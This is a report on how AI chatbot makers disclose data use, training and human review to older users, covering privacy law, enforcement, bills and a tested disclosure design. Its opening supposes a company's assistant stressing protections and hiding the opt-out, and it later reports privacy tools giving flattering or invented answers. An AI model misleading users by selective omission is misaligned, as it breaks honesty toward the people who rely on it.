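A company has a conflict of interest when its assistant explains its privacy policy. The company decides how the assistant behaves, and it benefits if users trust it and don't opt out of having their data used for training. The assistant could describe the company's protections at length and mention the opt-out only when asked, without saying anything false.

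This comparison does not show that companies do this deliberately. GPT-4o's mistake favoured OpenAI, but the model may have been trained on wrong or outdated text. DeepSeek's newer model mentioned a leak of users' chat histories, even though this reflected badly on the company. Independent tools can also describe a policy too favourably. In one answer, PRISMe described TikTok's data as going mainly to TikTok itself and "trusted partners", a flattering phrase that probably came from the policy.

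A company could also give its own assistant access to the user's country, plan and settings. The assistant could then tell the woman whether training was on for her account, which an outside tool can't do unless she gives it access. She can check the answer by opening the setting. If she wants to know whether the company's practices should worry her, an independent source is a better choice.

### Asking instead of reading

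A reliable tool would remove several obstacles for an older person who would rather ask than read. She could ask about "staff" without guessing the company's word for them, request a shorter answer, or speak if typing was difficult. Two PRISMe participants suggested adding spoken answers.

PRISMe itself would not help her much with an AI assistant on a phone or a smart speaker, because it works in a computer's browser. It was also poor at explaining how to change settings. In three cases, its first version could not give step-by-step instructions, which someone needs to turn off training.

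Asking can also reveal private information. If the woman types, "Can anyone read what I told you about my husband's dementia?", she repeats his diagnosis, and OpenAI collects the question like any other message. If she asks another company's chatbot, that company receives the diagnosis too. She could avoid this by asking, "Can staff read health information in chats?" A browser tool such as PRISMe also has to detect which websites she visits so it can fetch their policies. Freiberger and colleagues note that a smaller model on the user's own computer would be more private but would probably give worse answers.

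Other companies may receive the question too. *Tracking Conversations* (2026) compares the data that 20 chatbots sent to outside companies with what their privacy policies disclosed. Three of the chatbots, ChatOn, SeaArt and Genspark, sent the text of conversations to Microsoft Clarity, an analytics service. Their policies named some recipients but not Clarity, so an AI explanation based only on those policies would have left it out.

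None of these studies tested a tool on a group of older adults. The oldest PRISMe participant was 64. About 31 of the 449 people in the study by Mori and colleagues were 60 or over, and only two were at least 70. They all read the policies themselves, so their scores don't show how well a tool would have helped them.

Freiberger and colleagues expect invented answers to be most harmful to people who know little about privacy or want a quick result. More knowledgeable participants tended to ask for evidence from the policy. An older user who turned to the tool because the policy was too hard to read might have trouble checking the tool's answer against the policy.

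## What does the law require, and is it enforced?

European and Californian law requires privacy policies to be easy to understand, but neither sets a minimum readability score or makes companies test their policies on older readers. In American states without a privacy law, people rely mainly on a ban on deception, which covers misleading policies but seldom requires companies to publish clear ones. Regulators have rarely enforced these rules against the makers of AI assistants, and a court has annulled the best-known fine, Italy's €15 million penalty against OpenAI.

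| Law | What companies must disclose | How clearly | Age and disability | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU privacy law (GDPR) | What data they use, why, who receives it and for how long | "Clear and plain language" | Names children, not older people | National data protection authorities |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | That the user is dealing with an AI | Clearly, by the first interaction | Must meet accessibility rules | National authorities and, for some systems, the European Commission |
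| California privacy law | Much the same as the GDPR, and whether they sell the data | Plain language without jargon | Must be accessible to disabled people | A state privacy agency and the attorney general |
| US law on deception | No general list | Must not mislead a reasonable consumer | Considers older people if the product targets them | Federal Trade Commission and the states |

### European privacy law

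The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied across the European Union since 2018, and Britain kept a version of it after leaving the EU. Article 13 lists what a company must tell people when it collects their data. According to CMS (2026), an international law firm, the list includes who the company is, why and on what legal grounds it uses the data, who receives the data, how long the company keeps it, and what rights people have.

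Article 14 of the GDPR covers data that a company gets from someone other than the person the data is about. If a woman in Dublin told ChatGPT about her husband's dementia, OpenAI would in principle have to explain to the husband, too, how it uses his data. The article has exceptions where this would be impossible or take disproportionate effort. A chatbot company that doesn't know who the husband is would probably rely on these exceptions.

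Article 12 requires the information to be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible, and in clear and plain language, particularly when it is addressed to a child. The Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on transparency under Regulation 2016/679* (2017) explain how Europe's privacy regulators interpreted these words.

Under the Working Party's guidelines, information is intelligible if an average member of the intended audience would understand it. For ElliQ, which is built for older people, the average user might be 80. ChatGPT's average user is much younger, so OpenAI could meet the standard with a policy that most 80-year-olds can't follow. The guidelines also have a section on "children and other vulnerable people", but being 74 doesn't make someone vulnerable, and a company may not know which of its users have trouble reading.

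The guidelines suggest that a company unsure whether people will understand its policy could try it on a panel of users or test its readability, but they don't require either. However, the GDPR requires companies to be able to demonstrate that they are transparent, and a company that had never tested its policy on anyone would have little evidence of this.

The guidelines are more precise about how easy the privacy policy should be to find. Every page of a website should have a visible link to it under a familiar name such as "Privacy", and a link in a colour that makes it hard to notice doesn't count as accessible. For an app, people should be able to read the information before they download it, and afterwards the information should never be more than "two taps away". The policy should also be specific to the app, not just the company's general policy.

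The two-tap limit applies to the information, not to the controls it describes. In the phone app, it takes four taps to reach the switch that stops ChatGPT from training on chats, but that alone would not conflict with this advice.

Lawyers also have to reconcile the brevity required by Article 12 with the completeness required by Article 13. CMS recommends a layered notice, with the main purpose, recipients, storage period and rights in the first layer and full details below. A company could follow this advice and still not mention in the first layer that people read some chats. The guidelines partly address this by saying that companies should separately spell out the most important consequences of any complex or unexpected use of data.

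The Working Party also wanted information to be "concrete and definitive". The usual storage period in the policies Heino and colleagues read was "as long as necessary", which hardly meets that standard.

A smart speaker can't meet these duties by speech alone. *General Requirements for the Information (Article 12 GDPR)*, a commentary by the lawyer Thomas Helbing, says that purely oral information isn't sufficient, although a company may explain its practices aloud if the person asks. Helbing adds that people must have a real chance to take note of the information before the company collects their data, though they don't have to read it.

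A company that breaks these rules risks a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. People can also claim compensation, but the German awards that CMS lists range from €250 to €1,000. Few would find it worthwhile to sue over an unclear policy for that amount.

### What the AI Act adds

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design chatbots and voice assistants so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. They must give this information clearly, no later than the first interaction, and in line with accessibility rules. Anyone operating a companion device that infers its owner's emotions from their face or voice must tell the people exposed to it that it does so.

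These duties took effect on 2 August 2026, the date set in the Act that the EU adopted in 2024. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed giving existing systems more time to comply with a separate duty in the same article, the duty to mark AI-generated content. It did not propose delaying the duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI.

Article 50 might help an older person who doesn't realise that a voice on the phone is a machine. A chatbot could comply fully by displaying "You are chatting with an AI", but the 74-year-old with the blood pressure tablets already knows this. Article 50 doesn't require the company to explain training, human review or storage, so the GDPR remains the main source of those duties.

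### California's regulations

California's privacy law covers most large companies that handle Californians' data. Its regulations require privacy policies and other notices to use plain language, avoid legal and technical jargon, and be readable on small screens. At or before collection, the company must state what kinds of data it collects, why, whether it sells or shares them, and how long it keeps each kind or how it decides how long to keep it.

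The regulations are stricter about choices than about wording. Where people have a right to refuse, refusing must not take longer than agreeing. A company that sells or shares data from a connected device, such as a smart television, must tell people about their right to opt out in a way that they will encounter while using the device, so a web page that the owner never visits would not be enough. But Californians have no general right to stop a company from training its own AI on their chats, so these rules don't necessarily apply to the training switch.

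The California Privacy Protection Agency and the state's attorney general enforce the law. In 2025, the agency fined Honda $632,500, partly because its cookie tool required two steps to refuse cookies and one to accept them. It fined the retailer Tractor Supply $1.35 million, partly because its privacy policy didn't tell customers about their rights. Neither case was about AI or difficult language. A regulator can prove much more easily that a company demanded an extra click or left out a required statement than that a sentence was unclear.

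### When an unclear policy is deceptive

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can act against a company whose statements or omissions are likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. Under its 1983 policy statement on deception, if a practice targets a particular group, such as older people, the FTC asks how a reasonable member of that group would understand it. As in Europe, this test helps users of ElliQ more than older users of ChatGPT.

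The ban on deception covers omissions, which readability formulas don't detect. If a company wrote "You can delete your chats at any time" but kept chats its reviewers had seen, the FTC could argue that the sentence was deceptive, even if it was easy to read.

In 2023, Amazon agreed to pay $25 million to settle a similar FTC case about its voice assistant, Alexa. According to the government's complaint, Amazon had assured users that they could delete their voice recordings and location data, but kept some of the data anyway. The penalty was for allegedly breaking a law on children's data, and Amazon denied breaking the law. The case still shows that the FTC can check whether a company deletes data as promised.

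The FTC also warned AI companies in 2024 that quietly loosening their privacy terms to train on people's data might be unfair or deceptive. Whether that warning applies to OpenAI's November change to its health notice depends partly on whether the company uses conversations people had under the earlier promise.

This approach punishes companies for specific promises that turn out to be false, so it works poorly against vague policies. A company that writes only that it "may" use data "to improve our services" has promised very little that could turn out to be false.

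Each state also has a law against deceptive practices, and some give extra protection to older people. California courts can add up to $2,500 to the penalty for each unfair or deceptive act against someone aged 65 or over, so the person's age matters only after a company has broken the law.

### Accessibility law

Accessibility law helps people who can't see or operate a privacy notice more than people who can't understand it. The Americans with Disabilities Act requires businesses open to the public to communicate effectively with disabled customers, but US courts disagree on whether it covers companies that exist only online. Old age is also not in itself a disability, so a woman with cataracts may have a claim when a woman with ordinary ageing eyesight does not.

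In the EU, the European Accessibility Act has applied to many consumer products and services since June 2025. It covers online services through which consumers make contracts, which probably includes the pages where people subscribe to a chatbot. The limitations the act is meant to address include age-related impairments.

Technical standards make some of these duties measurable. California's regulations refer to the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, the most widely used standard. At the level that laws usually require, ordinary text needs a contrast ratio of at least 4.5 to 1 against its background, so software can detect a grey link that is too pale. The standard also requires a simpler version or other help when a text demands more than about nine years of schooling, but only at its strictest level, which laws seldom impose.

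### A minimum score or a tested form

Lawmakers have regulated difficult language more precisely in insurance than in privacy. Many US states have adopted versions of a model law that requires insurance policies to score at least 40 on the Flesch reading ease scale. Florida requires 45. The scale uses the same two measurements as the Flesch-Kincaid grade, but a higher score means an easier text:

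score = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words ÷ sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables ÷ words)

OpenAI's 13-word sentence about inferring characteristics has 25 syllables and scores 31, so it would fail. Replacing "characteristics" with "traits" would raise the score to 57, which would pass comfortably. The average website policy in Wagner's 2021 sample would fail in every state that sets a minimum score.

Under the model law, an officer of the insurer certifies the score when the company submits the insurance policy to the state. The text must be in at least ten-point type, and a policy of more than 3,000 words needs a table of contents or an index. The average chatbot privacy policy is long enough that it would need one under this rule.

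The main advantage of a numerical minimum is that it is quick to apply and gives a definite result. A regulator could score every chatbot policy on the market in an afternoon. A company would know before publication whether it had complied, whereas no one can be sure in advance whether a policy is "clear and plain".

A minimum score also gives companies less reason than a ranking does to leave out exceptions. The sentence "You can delete your chats at any time" scores 93. Adding the exception for reviewed chats lowers the score to 85. Leaving it out would help a company seeking the industry's best score, but not one that only has to reach 45.

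Other tricks would still work. The model law counts words before a colon or semicolon as a sentence. OpenAI's 61-word sentence about who receives personal data scores −40. If the company put a colon before the list and semicolons between its ten items, the score would rise to 17 with no change in wording. The model law also lets insurers exclude defined terms and medical terms from the calculation. If the same rule applied to privacy policies, OpenAI could define "Content" and "affiliates" and then exclude them, although readers may need help with these very words.

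A more basic objection is that a better score may not improve average comprehension, as the Behavioural Insights Team's trial of shorter words and sentences showed. The minimum score of 45 is also well below the 60 to 70 that makes a text easy for most people. A company that barely met it could advertise its policy as "certified readable" even if many of its customers couldn't follow it.

Federal regulators took another approach with American banks, which must tell customers how they share personal information. In 2009, the regulators published a two-page model form for these notices. They developed it by interviewing consumers, then tested it against other notices with about 1,000 people. Its main table lists seven reasons for sharing data, such as marketing. Beside each one, the bank states whether it shares data for that reason and whether the customer can limit this. Banks don't have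 to use the form, but a notice that uses it properly counts as compliant.

A bank can't use semicolons to make this form seem more readable than it is, because regulators fixed most of the wording. The form was also developed through tests with readers, whereas the insurance minimum is based on a formula. But the form works because banks share data for fairly few reasons, most of which allow a yes or no answer. Its table would suit a question such as "Do you train on my chats, and can I stop it?", but not "How long do you keep my chats?" if the answer depends on the user's settings and on whether a reviewer has read the chats. AI products also change much faster than bank accounts, so regulators would have to revise an AI version often.

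Under the European Accessibility Act, information about consumer banking may not be more complex than level B2 (upper intermediate) on the scale that language teachers use. The scale describes what a reader can do and doesn't depend on counting syllables, so punctuation can't change a text's level. But two experts could disagree about whether a paragraph is at B2.

A minimum readability standard would help reject the worst policies before anyone spends money testing them. But it would be a poor definition of clarity, because a company could meet the minimum and then stop trying to make its policy clearer.

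### The Italian fine

Italy's data protection authority investigated ChatGPT after a data leak in March 2023. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024) sets out its charges, several of which concern the privacy policy in force that month. The policy was available only in English. People signing up couldn't read it before entering their data, because of where OpenAI had put the link. In the authority's view, the policy also failed to mention training, because it listed only general purposes such as improving the services and conducting research.

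The authority also objected to the structure of OpenAI's privacy policy. The policy put the kinds of data in one section and the purposes in another, so readers couldn't tell which data OpenAI used for which purpose. This flaw matters in practice, because nearly all the readers in the experiment by Mori and colleagues failed as a result of it.

OpenAI replied that its references to improving services and conducting research covered training. Few ordinary readers would have understood them that way. OpenAI also argued that, from ChatGPT's launch, a pop-up had warned people before their first chat that AI trainers might review conversations, and had asked them not to share sensitive information. This argument was better, because people were more likely to see the pop-up than anything in the policy.

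In November 2024, the authority fined OpenAI €15 million for these and other violations, including the lack of age checks. It also ordered a six-month information campaign in the Italian media. On 18 March 2026, the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the whole decision.

Under the GDPR, a company with a base in the EU normally answers to the authority of the country where that base is. OpenAI had no recognised base in the EU when Italy opened its formal case in January 2024, but the Irish authority recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary on 15 February. The Italian authority argued that it could still punish earlier violations. The court held that the Italian authority should have passed the case to Ireland, because it had not yet made a final decision. The court did not rule on whether the policy was clear.

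In its analysis *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), the law firm ADVANT Nctm expects the Irish authority to take up the charges and describes the Italian case as closed only "for now". But any Irish decision would be about a policy that OpenAI replaced more than three years ago.

### Other enforcement

The day after the judgment, Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) summed up Europe's record as "One Fine, Zero Survivors". This seems to overlook Italy's €5 million fine in 2025 against Luka, the maker of the AI companion Replika, which was partly for an inadequate privacy policy. Even counting that fine, there would be only two in more than three years. Out-Law News reports that the Irish authority has also opened an inquiry into the training of Grok that covers transparency. It concerns public posts on X,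 not private chats.

Also on 19 March, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, launched a joint action on transparency. According to the EDPB's *CEF 2026* (2026), 25 authorities planned to contact companies in different sectors and check their compliance with Articles 12 to 14. Some would open enforcement cases and others would only gather facts. The authorities were to compare their findings in the second half of 2026 and then draft a joint report, which CMS expects in 2027. The EDPB has not yet published results.

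The report may contain little about AI assistants, because authorities join voluntarily and can choose their own targets. The authority in the German state of Brandenburg chose to focus on recruitment agencies. The rules could also change before the report appears, because the European Commission's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws, would alter Articles 12 to 15.

Canadian regulators have looked more closely at what privacy information says. In May 2026, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026) reported the findings of four federal and provincial authorities on ChatGPT's early models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Three of the four accepted that OpenAI's privacy information was generally easy to reach and in plain language, but still found that OpenAI had broken the law because key details were incomplete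 or unclear. For example, readers might not have realised that OpenAI could train on what other people had written about them on a blog or discussion forum.

The same three authorities concluded that OpenAI should have obtained express consent before training on users' chats, since many people were unaware of the practice or didn't understand what it involved. Quebec's authority applied a different law and reached a narrower conclusion. It accepted what OpenAI told account holders and phone app users, but not what the company told users of the free web version. It also found that training should have been off by default.

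These findings matter more for older users than the Italian fine does. Under them, plain wording and complete information are separate issues, and people's poor understanding of AI training is a reason to ask for consent. However, the findings cover OpenAI's practices when it launched the two models, and the company has since changed its documents.

### The Senior Chatbot Protection Act

In the United States, Senators Mark Kelly and Jim Justice introduced a bill in July 2026 that refers directly to older adults' needs. The bill was still with the Senate Commerce Committee at the end of August, according to LegiScan's *US SB5117* (2026). It will have no legal force unless Congress passes it.

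The U.S. Senate's *Senior Chatbot Protection Act of 2026* (2026) would cover chatbots on websites, in apps, in voice assistants and in connected devices. It defines an older adult as someone aged 65 or over, but most of its protections would apply to users of any age. A chatbot would have to tell people that it is not human, and whether and in what circumstances humans review conversations. If someone asked for personal advice about a serious decision, it would also have to tell them that it is not a licensed professional and that no professional privilege protects the conversation.

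Companies would have to make these disclosures readable, easy to understand and compatible with assistive technology, "taking into consideration the needs of older adults". This clause covers only the disclosures in the same paragraph of the bill, so OpenAI could comply with it and leave its privacy policy as difficult as it is now.

One of those disclosures is about human review, which makes the limitation less serious. The woman with the tablets could learn without opening the policy whether staff might read what she typed about her husband, but she would still need the policy to find out how long OpenAI keeps the conversation.

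The emphasis on the chatbot's own disclosures fits the sponsor's stated aim. Senator Mark Kelly's one-page summary, *Senior Chatbot Protection Act* (2026), states that users should understand what the system is and what it can and cannot do. It doesn't mention how hard privacy policies are to read.

#### Consent to training

A company would need a user's consent before training on their information. It would have to ask in a separate, conspicuous notice and describe the practice in simple language. The option to refuse would have to be at least as prominent as the option to agree and require no more steps. Continued use of the chatbot would not count as consent.

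The bill would reverse OpenAI's current default. OpenAI would not train on data from people who never changed their settings, and they would no longer have to work out that "Improve the model for everyone" is the setting to turn off. The bill requires consent from "a user" but doesn't settle whether a son who sets up his mother's account could give it.

#### Limits on conversations

Under the bill, a company could collect, process, keep or disclose conversations only when necessary, for example to provide the service, prevent fraud or obey other laws. Users could agree to some further uses of ordinary conversations. The bill has no such exception for conversations about "high-stakes decisions", which include starting, stopping or materially changing a medication. Halving a blood pressure tablet would almost certainly qualify, so OpenAI could not keep the woman's conversation for an unrelated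 purpose even if she agreed.

The company would first have to recognise what the conversation was about, and its software might miss a worried question about dizziness.

The drafting also leaves it unclear whether companies could train on conversations at all. One provision allows training with consent. Another bars companies from processing conversations beyond what is necessary, and its exception for consent covers transcribing, recording, keeping and disclosing them, but not processing. Read literally, the second provision would forbid training on conversations even with users' consent. The senators probably didn't intend that, because the first provision would then have little effect.

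#### Enforcement and timing

The FTC and state officials would enforce the bill's protections. A knowing or reckless violation could cost a company up to $50,000. For a first violation, the company would usually have 60 days to fix the problem and avoid a civil penalty.

The FTC would also have to write rules on the form and timing of the disclosures and publish example templates. It could use them to set a measurable standard. The FTC would have a year to finish this work, but most of the duties would start after 180 days, so companies might have to design their notices before seeing the templates.

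### The consumer groups' model bill

Six months earlier, three American advocacy groups had published a template for lawmakers, the *People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026). It defines consent to training in almost the same way as the Senate bill, but allows fewer ways around it.

| Issue | Senate bill | Model bill |
|---|---|---|
| Training on adults' chats | Only with consent | Only with consent |
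| Request for consent | Separate and in easy language | The same, and usable by disabled people, in every language the chatbot offers |
| Accepting general terms | Not enough, because the request must be separate | Expressly not enough |
| Users who refuse training | No specific protection | No higher prices or worse service |
| Advertising based on chats | No specific ban | Banned |
| Keeping chats | Only as necessary, or longer with consent for ordinary conversations | No more than ten years, with legal exceptions |
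| Older adults | Disclosures must consider their needs | Not mentioned |
| Who can take a company to court | The FTC and states | Government officials and users |

The model bill would better protect people who never read a notice, because some of its bans apply whatever the user has agreed to. But the ten-year limit on keeping chats is surprisingly generous, given that Google keeps reviewed chats for three years. The Senate bill is better on readability for older people, but a company could argue for years about whether it had taken their needs "into consideration".

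The model bill contains one standard that anyone could check, which would require the notice that the user is talking to a chatbot to be at least as large as the largest other text on the screen. The request for consent to training, which older users have more need to read, would only have to be "clear and conspicuous".

State legislatures may act before Congress does. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 100 chatbot bills introduced in the states this year. The Senate bill would leave in place any state law that protects users at least as well, so a company might have to meet several definitions of "easy to understand" at once.

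## What would a usable disclosure contain, and how would it be tested?

A usable disclosure would answer six questions on one page, put a control beside each answer, and leave the rest to the full privacy policy. To test it, a company would ask older adults to find an answer in the app, explain it, and change a setting. About 96 people are enough to estimate an 80% success rate to within 8 percentage points.

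Nobody has tested this proposal as a whole. Trials of plain wording and short formats had mixed results, so a company should judge its draft by how well it tests.

A good starting point is ISO's international standard *Plain language* (ISO 24495-1, 2023). Its four principles are that a document should be relevant, findable, understandable and usable. Its definition of readers includes people who have a document read to them, by a person or a device, so the standard suits a notice that a smart speaker reads aloud. If the needs of two audiences conflict, the main audience has priority, as the taxpayer does over the tax agency on a tax form. Privacy policies have a similar conflict, because users want a quick answer and regulators want a complete record. A company can serve both by putting a short page in front of the full policy.

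### Six questions on one page

The page below is for an invented chatbot with practices similar to those of ChatGPT and Gemini.

| Question | Answer | What you can do |
|---|---|---|
| What do you keep? | Everything you type, say or upload, including what you tell us about other people. | Open "My chats" to see it |
| Do you train your AI on it? | Yes, unless you turn this off. | Switch off "Train on my chats" |
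| Who can read it? | Our staff and contractors read some chats to improve the AI and to check for misuse. If you turn off training, they may still check for misuse. | Switch off "Train on my chats" to limit this |
| How long do you keep it? | Until you delete it, then up to 30 days. If our staff have read a chat, we keep it for up to three years, even if you delete it. | Press "Delete this chat" |
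| Who else gets it? | Companies that run our computers, and the police or courts if the law requires it. | You cannot turn this off |
| How do I stop or delete everything? | You can delete all your chats or close your account. We still keep chats our staff have read. | Press "Delete all my chats", or call us |

The answer about what the company keeps mentions other people because a word such as "Content" does not tell users that information about other people is included. Training needs its own line because many chatbot users do not know about it. Christakis recommends that every chatbot carry a standard notice stating that people may read chats and how long the chats they have read are stored. The storage answer therefore gives the exception for those chats straight after the rule. The answer about other recipients states that there is no setting to control this, so that nobody wastes time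 looking for one. The deletion answer repeats the exception because someone who closes an account may read only that line.

The controls are beside the answers because the older voice assistant users interviewed by Bonilla and Martin-Hammond wanted each explanation linked to the steps for acting on it.

The page has about 180 words, which would take an average reader 45 seconds. Older adults kept the NameDrop policy open for a median of 24 seconds, enough time for an average reader to get through the first three answers on this page, so the order of the answers matters.

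One answer is shorter because the invented company follows another of Christakis's recommendations and never lets a thumbs-up override a user's choice to turn off training. OpenAI does allow this override, so it would have to add a sentence about it or end the practice.

Some practices are too complicated for one general answer. Google keeps Gemini chats for 72 hours if the user has turned off Keep Activity, and otherwise for 3, 18 or 36 months or indefinitely, depending on another setting. Google has each signed-in user's settings, so the page in the app could show only the retention period that applies to them, followed by the exception for reviewed chats. A printed page would have to give the default and explain how to check for a different setting.

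### Where the page would appear

A new user should see the page during setup, before sending a message, because they may already have shared something by the time a later warning appears. One of Bonilla and Martin-Hammond's interviewees suggested a class for anyone who buys a voice assistant. The app should show the page again when someone first signs in on another device, in case a relative did the setup.

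After that, a button labelled "Your privacy" should stay in one place beside the message box. W3C, which develops web standards, recommends in *Making Content Usable for People with Cognitive and Learning Disabilities* (2021) that people be able to reach important information without scrolling and that controls not move unexpectedly. A fixed button helps most when someone has found the page before but can't remember how.

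A smart speaker should respond to "What do you do with what I say?" It should answer one question at a time, then offer to repeat the answer or continue. W3C warns against voice menus that make people remember a particular number or term. The owner should be able to say "Stop training on what I say" and hear the speaker confirm the change.

A companion device should come with a printed copy of the page, because the older person may never open the app. The copy needs a date and a telephone number, because nobody can update it once it is in someone's home.

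Someone who still can't find or use the answer should be able to call a staff member. Staff need to have the same six answers and be able to change the setting during the call, after checking who the caller is. The company should never call customers first about privacy settings, because a scammer could easily imitate such a call.

### Wording, type size and contrast

Medicine leaflets are a useful model for the details. The European Commission's *Guideline on the Readability of the Labelling and Package Leaflet* (2009) recommends limiting lists to five or six items and giving each instruction before its reason. A privacy page could follow this order with "Leave out names, because our staff may read this chat."

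A privacy page needs some rules of its own:

- **Use one name for each thing.** If the page calls a conversation a "chat", it should not also call it "Content" or "activity".
- **Copy labels exactly.** A reader who looks for "Train on my chats" won't recognise a switch called "Improve the model for everyone".
- **Put an exception next to its rule.** Many readers will stop once they think they have the answer.
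- **Explain "train" where it first appears.** The word is familiar, but this meaning isn't.

The European Commission sets a minimum of 9-point type for medicine leaflets but recommends type as large as possible. A printed page of 180 words has room for 16-point type, which would be better for readers in their eighties. On a screen, people should be able to double the size of the text without losing any of it.

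The strictest level of the web accessibility standard requires a contrast ratio of 7 to 1 between text and background, well above the usual legal minimum. Black text on white easily meets it, and designers have little reason to use paler text on a privacy page.

The European Commission advises against underlining because it makes the shapes of words harder to recognise, while W3C recommends the familiar blue underlined link. A company can follow most of both sets of guidance by underlining only links.

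Some people will need more than plain language. ISO distinguishes it from "easy language", which is for people who have difficulty understanding what they read, for example because of a health condition. A company could offer an easy-language version to anyone who wants one.

### Change notices and one current version

When a privacy policy changes, users need to know the old rule, the new one, the date of the change and what they can do. In 2025, for example, Anthropic announced a change without making it clear.

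*Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) explains that Anthropic switched from opt-in to opt-out training. But the summary in Anthropic's public list of changes, *Updates to our Privacy Policy* (2026), says the company may use chats "if you choose to allow us to". A reader could easily take this to mean that training was off until they turned it on.

Anthropic's pop-up for existing Claude users had the heading "Updates to Consumer Terms and Policies", according to MacRumors' *Anthropic Will Now Train Claude on Your Chats* (2025). The heading did not indicate that the pop-up contained a choice about training. People who did not want Anthropic to train on their chats had to switch off a setting labelled "You can help improve Claude".

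A clearer notice might be:

> Until now, we trained our AI on your chats only if you agreed. From 8 October, we will train on them unless you say no. This includes old chats that you open again.

Two buttons of equal size could follow, labelled "Train on my chats" and "Do not train on my chats". The notice needs its last sentence because Anthropic's *Updates to our consumer terms* applied the change to "new or resumed" chats. Someone who reopened a chat from the previous year about her tablets might not expect the new rule to apply to it. The notice would also have to cover chats that Anthropic flags for safety or that users report.

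A company should keep its current policy at one address, with the date at the top. Anthropic's label on replaced policies appears only at the top, so someone who prints a later page or follows a link into the middle of the document could miss it. Replaced policies should show the label on every screen and printed page.

### Rewriting OpenAI's training clause

OpenAI explains model training in two sentences of its US policy of 10 September 2026. In the first, it states that it "may use Content you provide us to improve our Services", for example to train ChatGPT's models. The second links to instructions for opting out.

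The clause has 42 words and 60 syllables:

grade = 0.39 × (42 ÷ 2) + 11.8 × (60 ÷ 42) − 15.59 = 9.5

This is about six grades easier than the average chatbot policy. The more serious problem is that the conditions are in other parts of the policy, the health notice and OpenAI's help pages. A version for people with personal ChatGPT accounts could bring them together:

> We may use your chats to train our AI unless you turn this off. Training means our AI learns from people's chats. Your chats include what you type or say, files and pictures you add, and data from apps you connect. We do not train on medical records you connect, but we may train on chats about them. To turn training off, open Settings, choose Data controls, and switch off "Improve the model for everyone". Voice mode has its own switch. If you are not signed in, do this in every browser you use. The switch covers new chats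 only. If you tap thumbs up or thumbs down on an answer, we may still train on that whole chat. We do not train on Temporary Chats. If you delete a chat, we may still keep a copy for training if we have already separated it from your account. Work accounts have different rules.

The new version has 12 sentences, 151 words and 194 syllables:

grade = 0.39 × (151 ÷ 12) + 11.8 × (194 ÷ 151) − 15.59 = 4.5

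It is five grade levels easier to read but more than three times as long. Readers who want the details could reach it with one tap from the six-question page.

Ten conditions have to survive any further editing.

| Condition | What a reader might wrongly believe without it |
|---|---|
| Training is on until the user turns it off | Doing nothing means no training |
| It covers speech, files, pictures and connected apps | Only typed words count |
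| Medical records are exempt, but chats about them are not | Everything about health is exempt |
| Voice mode has a separate switch | One switch covers speech too |
| Signed-out users must choose in each browser | A choice on the laptop also covers the tablet |
| The switch covers new chats only | Turning it off also protects old chats |
| Rating an answer can override the choice | A thumbs-up sends only a thumbs-up |
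| Temporary Chats are exempt | There is no way to ask one question without training |
| Copies already separated from the account may survive deletion | Deleting a chat removes every copy |
| Work accounts have different rules | The same default applies at work |

OpenAI promises in its explanation of training that it will not train on "new conversations" after someone opts out. The editor would still need to ask the company whether it may train on old chats that it has not yet used.

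OpenAI also states in its policy that it uses de-identified data to improve its services, but does not make clear in that section whether the training switch stops this. Google states more explicitly that Gemini's settings do not stop the company from anonymising chats and using the resulting data to improve its services.

### Designing the test

EU law requires medicine leaflets, such as those for blood pressure tablets, to reflect consultations with patients, but a chatbot company can publish a privacy policy without testing it on users. In the presentation *User test*, Sherwood, an assessor at Sweden's medicines agency, sums up what people do in a leaflet test as "find, understand, act". A test of a privacy policy can use the same three steps.

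#### Who takes part

The company should recruit 96 people aged 65 to 90, with 32 in each of three age bands (65–74, 75–84 and 85–90). Half of each band should be people who seldom use a smartphone or computer. Recruiters would need to look in places like senior centres and libraries, because an online panel would miss many of these people. Another 96 people aged 25 to 44 would take the same test, to show whether a problem is specific to older users.

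The older group should include some people with memory problems who can consent. W3C's *Usability Testing, Focus Groups and Feedback* (2021) recommends including people with age-related forgetfulness and different cognitive disabilities, because a design that suits one group can exclude another. For example, a page with fewer words and more numbers may help some people with dyslexia but be unusable for someone who struggles with numbers.

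Some participants should come with the relative who normally sets up their devices. The relative would set up the app alone, and the older person would then try to find the privacy page.

#### What they do

Each participant gets a test account that already contains a chat about a new medicine, so nobody has to reveal their own health information. The tasks start on the chat screen, because starting on the privacy page would skip the hardest part, which is finding it.

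1. **Find.** The interviewer asks, "Could anyone who works for this company read this chat?" The participant has three minutes to find the answer. The question avoids the page's own wording, so that people can't simply match words.
2. **Explain.** The participant explains the answer in their own words, as they would to a friend. The interviewer then asks separately whether they believe the company.
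3. **Act.** The participant tries to turn off training without help, and the interviewer checks whether the setting has changed.

The interviewer repeats the first two steps for the other five questions, asking them in a different order for each person. Two scorers who don't know the participants' ages check each explanation against a list of required points. A full answer about who can read the chat would say that staff or contractors can, and that turning off training doesn't stop checks for misuse.

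The test has a time limit because people give up at home. But some slow readers would succeed with more time, so the interviewer should let them continue past the limit and record late successes separately.

At the end, the interviewer asks what would happen to the chat if the participant deleted it. A participant who says it would always disappear has missed the most important exception.

#### How many people are needed

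The sample size depends on the success rate the company expects (p) and the margin of error it will accept (d). For a rate of 80% and a margin of 8 points, with the usual 95% confidence:

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ d² = 3.84 × 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 0.08² ≈ 96

If 77 of the 96 older participants succeed, the true rate is probably between 72% and 88%. A company that wanted to be confident that the true rate is at least 80% would need about 85 successes. The margin of error for each age band of 32 people would be about 14 percentage points, so the company could detect only serious problems within a band.

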